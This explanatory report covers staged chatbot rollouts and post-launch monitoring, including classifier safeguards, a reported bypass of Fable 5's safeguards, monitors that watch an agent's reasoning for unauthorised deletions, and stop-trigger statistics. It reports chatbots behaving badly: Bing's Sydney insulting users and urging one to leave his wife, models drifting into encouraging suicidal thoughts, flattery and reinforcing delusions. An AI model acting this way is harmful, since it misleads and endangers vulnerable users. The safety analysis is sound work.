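Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, two months after Glasswing began. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had new safeguards, and Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public launch.

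The main change was a set of classifiers, AI filters that detect dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detected one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and Anthropic told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

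A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it gave up much of the precision in Fable 5. The model's classifiers blocked many harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic was open about this choice, which let it release the rest of the model's abilities sooner.

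Fable 5 also launched with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, a policy that Anthropic withdrew a day later, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Apart from the question of honesty, hidden limits make the evidence from a first cohort less reliable, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the cause is a fault in the model or a deliberate restriction.

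Anthropic staged the launch by payment plan as well, but mainly because it couldn't predict demand. Customers who paid by usage got full access immediately. Subscribers were to have the model at no extra cost until 22 June, then pay for their use until Anthropic had more computing capacity. This order protected the servers and had little to do with which users could best cope with a fault.

The public release lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A developer can choose who gets access at each stage only by traits it can verify, and it needs to build those checks before the rollout depends on them.

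Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. Even so, the company trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

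Anthropic later narrowed the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that interventions on medical and biology questions would fall by 85%, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity per session. Starting with strict safeguards and loosening them is also a kind of staged rollout, in which the developer expands what users can do rather than the number of users. Early mistakes mostly cause annoyance, although they do real harm to a biologist whose legitimate work the classifiers block.

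### Does trusted access favour large firms?

Glasswing gave some of the world's richest companies early use of a powerful tool. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, argued that workers and watchdogs should be included too. The commercial advantage of early access may be just as important. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described two months of lobbying for access and suggested that security firms with access might build products their rivals couldn't match. OpenAI similarly gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

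Supporters reply that flaws in widely used software endanger everyone, so it makes sense to start with those who can fix them. When Apple or Google repairs a browser, its users are safer even if they have no connection to Glasswing. On the day of the announcement, the programmer and commentator Simon Willison wrote that the head start for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off (Willison, 2026). The supporters' argument is a strong reason to choose large software makers first, but a weaker reason to leave others out for long, because Apple won't repair a hospital's own old software. In June, when about 200 organisations were in the programme, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools.

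Anthropic has since widened access. Partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, but a rule change let them share findings with other companies, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that the company also committed up to $15 million to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States.

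In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Business customers could have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they couldn't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. Providing results instead of direct access lets many more people benefit at less risk, though small firms still have to buy the results from Anthropic or one of its partners.

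Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
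| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

An independent researcher can qualify for the lowest level with a paid account and proof of identity. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. These rules address much of the complaint about size, but large companies will still find it easier to meet the security requirements and supply the paperwork.

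They don't settle who should choose the participants. Anthropic reviews the applications, with the US government involved at the highest level, and may withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. When it launched Glasswing, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Choosing participants would be a good task to hand over first, because Anthropic sells the model and some applicants compete with its partners.

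## What should be measured after launch, and what should trigger a stop?

Once a cohort has a new version, the developer needs evidence of how that version behaves and rules for acting on the evidence. The easiest data to collect, such as ratings and hours of use, are poor at revealing harm. Reading conversations gives better evidence, but it costs more and intrudes on users' privacy.

### Sources of evidence and their gaps

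The developer of a hosted chatbot can draw on at least seven sources:

| Source | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | Whether the people who rate replies liked them | Harm that users enjoy or don't notice, and the views of people who never rate |
| Usage and retention | Sudden drops, such as when a feature breaks | Whether people come back because the chatbot helps them or because they depend on it |
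| Automatic classifiers | Known kinds of forbidden content, across all traffic and within seconds | New kinds of harm, and harm that depends on context |
| Model graders on sampled conversations | Subtler faults, such as flattery or lying about a tool | Failures too rare to appear in the sample, and faults the grader doesn't recognise |
| Clustering of similar conversations | Unexpected uses, and patterns across many accounts | Single severe cases |
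| User reports | Harm that happens outside the conversation | How common a fault is |
| Press and outside researchers | Cases the developer overlooked or did not publish | Ordinary cases that make no story |

Classifiers miss harmful content and flag harmless content. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, compared Anthropic's classifiers with a language model's ratings of the same conversations. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group, which involved unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed sexual content when the user asked for a translation, and they wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had rated its severity too low.

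User reports are more useful if the developer turns them into tests. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then measures how often a new model repeats that error.

### Finding problems nobody thought to look for

Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, sorts conversations by subject so that staff can look for problems without reading the conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and uses these to group summaries with similar meanings. A model then names the groups and arranges them from broad subjects to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio was 94% accurate. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

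Anthropic used Clio in October 2024 after launching a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, because its staff could not anticipate everything that might go wrong. Clio has also exposed abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and investigators found that they belonged to a coordinated spam operation. In a staged rollout, a developer could run the same analysis on the canary and control groups and look for clusters that appear in only one.

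Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for detecting a single extreme case. If it finds no sign of a harm, that does not prove the harm is absent. Tamkin and colleagues treat its clusters as leads for human investigators and do not automatically ban accounts based on them.

Later systems also rate how serious a problem is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) combined Clio with classifiers that scored 1.5 million Claude conversations for particular risks to the user. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4, described earlier, also searched real conversations for new problems.

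### Why approval can rise along with harm

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

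Some conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. In these, users who had taken on false beliefs still gave more approval than average, but users who had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgements gave much less, often because they regretted it. Ratings therefore reveal harm mainly when users notice it, so they can miss the harm to someone who has just accepted a conspiracy theory.

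Experiments can show how the same people would have rated a different reply, which these ratings cannot. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a model that did not flatter them. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update could also favor flattery, because it measured what users liked.

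Preference tests can also miss safety improvements. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes "safety summaries", which help the chatbot recognise danger that emerges over several messages. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. A company that kept only features that won A/B tests might have dropped the summaries.

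Engagement is misleading for similar reasons. If a lonely user starts talking to a chatbot for three hours a day instead of one, usage and retention figures both improve. A developer should therefore never let a rise in approval or usage offset a rise in harm when deciding whether to widen a release.

Even a direct measure of harm can be misleading without a control group. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They could not tell whether the new models caused the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so risky conversations became a larger share of the data because there were fewer complaints about mistakes. If Anthropic had kept some randomly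 chosen users on the old models, it could have separated these explanations.

### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Consider a detector that catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
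| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The detector is accurate, but harmless conversations are so much more common than real cases that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

False flags make stop triggers less sensitive because they hide changes in the true rate of harmful conversations. If harmful conversations double from 100 to 200, flags rise only 9%, from 1,099 to about 1,198. A rule that stops the rollout when flags double would not take effect until harmful conversations had increased about twelvefold.

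The usual remedy is a second, more careful check of whatever the first one flags. If the second check confirms 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 94 harmful and 50 harmless conversations remain, so 65% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. OpenAI detects misuse of GPT-6 Astra this way. A fast classifier picks out messages about dangerous biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the reply.

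### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The percentages below are OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, published in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, slightly fewer than ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
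|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and searched ChatGPT traffic for matches. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. The estimated share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is one in 10,000, the same rate as in the detector example, and OpenAI acknowledges that it too had to accept some false matches to find a useful share of the real cases. It did not say how many of its flags were right or how many cases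 it missed, so readers cannot tell how far off the estimates might be.

Press coverage concentrated on the scale, as in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported experts' warnings that chatbots can encourage dependence and reinforce harmful patterns of thought. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT does this, because they count people who show signs of distress, many of whom would have been distressed without ChatGPT.

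The rate at which the chatbot responds badly to these people is more useful for deciding about a release. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and other mental health emergencies, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the rates before and after the update. The standard is also uncertain, since the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A stop trigger that depends on such judgements should use several reviewers and the same written guide throughout.

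### Why checking every day causes false alarms

A developer running a canary wants to check the results every day and stop as soon as they look bad. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once, but each further look gives chance another opportunity. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for two equally good treatments:

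| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Ten tests on separate data would give a 40% chance of a false alarm. The chance is only 19% here because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar. If the looks never end, a false alarm is certain eventually. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes this problem for models in permanent use.

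The simplest correction is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. For ten looks, the significance threshold at each look falls from 5% to about 1%. Pocock describes a lymphoma trial in which, at the fifth look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to another. In a single test, this difference would have been significant at the 5% level. The threshold for five looks was 1.58%, so the result was inconclusive.

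Netflix had this problem with Kayenta, the canary tool described earlier. Its Mann-Whitney test is valid only if it is run once, but developers kept repeating it to try to catch faults sooner. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) presents a replacement that stays valid however often anyone checks it. This sequential test puts a margin of error around each version's results, wide enough to hold throughout the canary, and raises an alarm when the margins no longer overlap. It detected a drop in successful video starts after 11 seconds and an increase in loading times after 65 seconds. The older method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Netflix collects these measurements very quickly, but no test can be that fast for a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000.

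### What vaccine monitoring adds

American health authorities have used sequential tests to monitor new vaccines since 2005, in a method called rapid cycle analysis. Each week or month, analysts compare the number of cases of a particular illness after vaccination (c) with the number they would expect if the vaccine had no effect (μ). When c is larger than μ, a common version of the test calculates:

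c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The result is the logarithm of how many times likelier the data are if the risk has risen than if it hasn't changed. If analysts expected 10 cases and saw 20, the result is 3.9, so the data are about 48 times likelier if the risk has doubled. With 14 cases it is 0.7, so the data are only about twice as likely if the risk has risen. Before they start, analysts set a threshold that keeps the chance of crossing it by luck at any point in the period to a chosen level, such as 5%.

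The method proved useful early on. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, it linked a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox to seizures in young children, which led to a new recommendation to give the chickenpox vaccine separately. It also found no link between a new meningitis vaccine and a nerve disorder, even though voluntary reports of the disorder had increased.

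It has raised false alarms too. In January 2023 it signalled a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 or over in the three weeks after a Pfizer-BioNTech Covid booster, and the authorities announced an investigation. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that no other monitoring system found the effect and that the signal faded over eight weeks. An automatic halt would have deprived people of the booster's protection. *Effectiveness of Bivalent mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19–Related Thromboembolic Events* estimates that such boosters reduced Covid-related blood clots, strokes and similar events by 47% among older Americans, compared with the original vaccine alone.

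Sequential tests correct for repeated looks but not for a bad comparison. When the designers of the American system first tried it on old data, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its safer successor. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to a strong change over time in recorded seizure rates, probably because hospitals had begun to collect more data. The first people vaccinated may also differ from those who come later. Gandhi and colleagues cite a shingles vaccine that at first seemed to increase the risk of a nerve disorder fivefold, an effect that did not last. A chatbot developer can avoid both problems by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and running both at the same time.

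Model graders can shift in the same way, because the company that supplies a grader may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items that people have already scored and having the current grader rescore them regularly. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect these items, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. When Li swapped one Gemini model for another as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the chatbot. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary test on the most recent results, gave false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

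### The six parts of a trigger

A promise to "monitor for self-harm" gives staff nothing to act on. A usable trigger has six parts, which the developer writes down before the rollout starts. Here is a complete example for a canary with 60,000 conversations a day and a control group of the same size:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Conversations in which the chatbot encourages self-harm. A classifier flags possible cases, and trained readers confirm them without knowing which version wrote the replies |
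| Baseline | The old version's rate in the control group on the same days |
| Time window | Ten days, with one check a day on all the data so far |
| Threshold | More confirmed cases in the canary than in the control group, with a p-value below 0.01 |
| Action | Software stops adding users to the canary and starts all new conversations on the old version |
| Person responsible | The safety lead on duty, who decides within four hours whether to investigate further or withdraw the version. Until that person decides, the old version stays |

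If the old version fails in one conversation in 10,000, the control group will have about six confirmed cases a day. With the detector described above, the readers would check about 130 flagged conversations a day across both groups. If the new version doubled the failure rate, the expected difference would cross the threshold on about the seventh day, allowing for the tendency of one user's conversations to be alike. By then the new version would have caused about 42 extra failures. If the rate rose fivefold, the difference would probably cross the threshold on the first day.

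Some failures are too serious for the developer to wait for a statistical test. If the new version gives someone instructions for suicide and the old one has never done so, one confirmed case should be enough to stop the canary.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a trigger the company uses while training and testing its models. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is strong because it calls for a pause even when the teams are unsure whether anything has gone wrong. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

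### Automatic stops and human decisions

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a similar monitor for public users. It runs when Astra uses tools, for example to edit files or browse the web. The monitor checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that Astra is going beyond what the user asked, such as deleting data or copying sensitive files without permission. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the task.

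OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the monitor intervenes, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action before they continue. Tasks sent to Astra through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stop. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI also acknowledges that harm may occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the task and does not approve each step beforehand.

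An automatic stop makes sense here because wrongly pausing a task only delays one user, while wrongly allowing it might destroy their files. Asking the user also works well for checking whether they wanted a folder deleted, but it works badly if the user is trying to misuse the model or is too distressed to judge whether a conversation is harming them.

Withdrawing a version from everyone is a bigger step, and people should usually make that decision. They can recognise a broken grader or a burst of publicity and weigh the harm against what users would lose. But people are slow, and staff may be reluctant to interrupt a popular launch. So it makes sense for software to halt the expansion, which causes little disruption and is easy to undo, and for a named person to decide whether to withdraw the version.

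### Monitoring and privacy

A person or a program has to read a reply to confirm that it is harmful. In ordinary use, Clio limits this intrusion on privacy by discarding clusters that come from only a few accounts and having a model check the remaining summaries for private details. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. But Tamkin and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

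Anthropic removes both protections when it uses Clio for safety investigations. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts. Without this access, the company could not ban a spam network, but users who read only about the ordinary protections would get the wrong impression.

Privacy rules also leave gaps in the evidence. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they could not see whether someone became more dependent over several months. OpenAI has a safeguard for Astra that combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations. This could reveal a crisis that no single conversation shows, but it requires keeping information about that crisis. OpenAI has also agreed not to retain some customers' data, so it cannot always explain to those customers why it paused a task.

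A developer can reduce the conflict by having software screen the conversations and people check only the ones it flags. In the self-harm example, people would read about 130 of 120,000 conversations a day, or roughly one in 900. Because most flags are false, almost all of the users whose conversations they read would have done nothing unusual. The developer should therefore remove names before anyone reads a conversation and delete the copies when the rollout ends.

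## Do limits on conversation length make chatbots safer?

A turn limit caps the number of exchanges a user can have with a chatbot in one conversation or one day. The developer of a hosted chatbot can impose one quickly, without retraining the model, so it is a useful emergency measure when long conversations go wrong. It is weaker as a permanent safeguard, because many failures appear within the first few turns and users can start a new conversation. The best-documented case is Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched without a limit in February 2023 and strictly limited ten days later.

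### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft added the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. Google had unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, days earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters that "the race starts today", according to Platformer. Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* that Nadella also wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google.

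The launch was nevertheless staged. People joined a waitlist, and by 22 February Microsoft had admitted more than a million of them in 169 countries, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) also describes months of preparation before the launch, including red teaming of the underlying model from late summer 2022 and several further rounds on Bing itself.

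These testers could talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked, and some conversations turned hostile or strange. The chatbot insulted the looks of Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin (WHYY, *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, 2023). In a two-hour chat on 14 February, it told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone.

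Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could repeat itself or reply in a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

The same post reported that 71% of testers had given Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs up. That figure covered answers to searches, so it didn't measure how the chatbot behaved in a two-hour chat. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful" among a million testers. But in Microsoft's data, about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If each of a million testers had held only one chat, about 10,000 chats would have been that long, and few of those testers were journalists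 who would publish the result.

### Warnings under the name Sydney

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, posted some of its replies on Microsoft's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023) notes in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Fortune could not independently confirm the replies, though they resembled those that Roose and others received. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was based on earlier models and was a precursor of the new Bing.

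The forum complaint had little visible effect. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a customer service representative who seemed not to understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of the product, said Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. However, Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix such replies.

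Engineers may have been working on the chatbot's tone without knowing about these posts. The posts show that at least one user had reported the problem before launch, but not that the people who approved the launch knew about it. They also suggest that conversation length was only part of the cause, since Gupta wrote that Sydney became rude after it was compared with another robot. The warning came from a small early cohort, but the company had no reliable way of getting it to the right people.

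### From five turns to thirty

Microsoft first limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day on 17 February, as OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported that day. After the fifth turn, Bing asked users to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier messages. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* justified the limit by saying that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns.

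Many testers asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began to relax the limit four days later:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (launch) | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Comeau (2023) gives the date of the first increase. Microsoft soon added a counter to each reply because users could not tell when a conversation was about to end. Mehdi attributed the March increase to "steady progress" in quality (Digital Trends, *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits*, 2023). About a week later, Endicott (2023) reported that Bing Chat supported 15 chats per session and 150 per day.

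Microsoft tried the 20-turn limit over a weekend "to see how things go", according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dates that change to 25 March, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) covers the last increase, to 30 turns per session and 300 per day. Microsoft was in effect staging the rollout of longer conversations, and it could have returned to the previous limit at any point.

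When Microsoft first raised the limit, it acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing" and gave this as its reason for testing in public. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that Microsoft had not released the product responsibly, given its scale. Microsoft's defence is only partly convincing. It would have had a hard time predicting that people would discuss their marriages with a search engine, but staff or paid testers could easily have talked to the chatbot for two hours.

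It is also unclear how much the limit itself helped. Microsoft's posts give no rate of hostile replies before or after the limit, and the company made other changes in the same weeks. Bing began refusing questions about its feelings, and gHacks reports that Microsoft added tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what. Either change could have made long chats safer without a limit.

By September 2023, Parakhin was saying that nobody reached 30 turns. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quotes him describing the limit as mostly a way to slow down automated users and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject. But this does not prove that few people wanted longer chats, because Bing had limited conversation length since its second week, and people who wanted a chatbot to keep them company for an evening had good reason to go elsewhere.

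### Do models get worse as conversations grow?

A model generates each reply from its context, which contains the system prompt and the conversation so far. A mistake or change of tone in one reply therefore becomes part of the input for the next.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary tasks by taking complete instructions, such as a maths puzzle about making snowballs, and having a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

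The main cause was that models guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it. Length mattered less. Two turns were enough to produce the effect, so a five-turn limit would not prevent it. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces of an instruction into a single message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original instruction. Two models also translated a document just as well when it came in instalments, because each new sentence left the earlier ones unchanged.

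Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward and found the loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested, and the models that did best with complete instructions did not always lose the least.

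These studies measure competence, but Bing's hostile replies look more like persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character its developer trained it to have. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found significant drift within eight rounds when the model LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors from Anthropic, looked for this drift inside three openly published models. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual helpful assistant, which gave the researchers a scale for tracking a model during a conversation.

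Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models close to the assistant end of the scale. Models drifted away from that end when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, as Roose had with Bing. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. A limit on turns would therefore interrupt long coding sessions, which carry little risk of this kind, just as it would interrupt conversations about despair.

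In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that the chatbot's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented.

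### Evidence from real conversations in 2026

The strongest recent evidence of harm comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which collected chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models the conversation up to a given message and had them write the next reply. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the context, the models failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

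Longer conversations also tend to contain more bad replies for a model to imitate. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of imitation from that of length by allowing for similar behaviour in earlier replies. Each 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or similarly personal behaviour by about 6. They found no clear effect on sycophancy.

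Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies, more than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%), although the rate fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. Even GPT-5.4 got worse with longer context, endorsing more delusions and discouraging violence less often. That context came from older conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, which may have led GPT-5.4 to give replies it would not have given by itself. But the test also left out memory and other features of real chatbots, so it may understate the danger.

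Those 350 messages amount to roughly 175 turns, so Bing's final limit of 30 turns would have cleared that history several times. But much can go wrong in far fewer turns. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, uses conversations with five user messages, which would fit within Bing's original limit. Only 6% of the failures it found were in the first reply, and about 60% were in the last two. The simulated pressure on the model grows with each message, so the test does not separate the effect of length from that of persistence.

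*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested some of the newest models on real conversations. Grok 4.7 did best, followed by GPT-6 Astra, but Grok still failed at least one check, such as the one for flattery, in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages. Some of this increase comes from how the benchmark counts failures, since each check on a conversation covers several replies.

A chatbot's early replies may matter more than the length of the conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) argues that every reply that leaves a delusion unchallenged makes it harder for the model to step in later. Its results are mixed, since long runs of indirect replies were associated with slightly more safety interventions. If the argument is right, a developer would do better to make early replies firmer than to limit the number of turns.

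### What a turn limit can and cannot do

A turn limit works in three ways. It clears the context, so the model's earlier mistakes are no longer part of its input. It limits how far the model can drift in one conversation. It also interrupts the user, who may then decide to stop. All three work only if the developer controls the service, since anyone who runs an openly published model can remove the limit.

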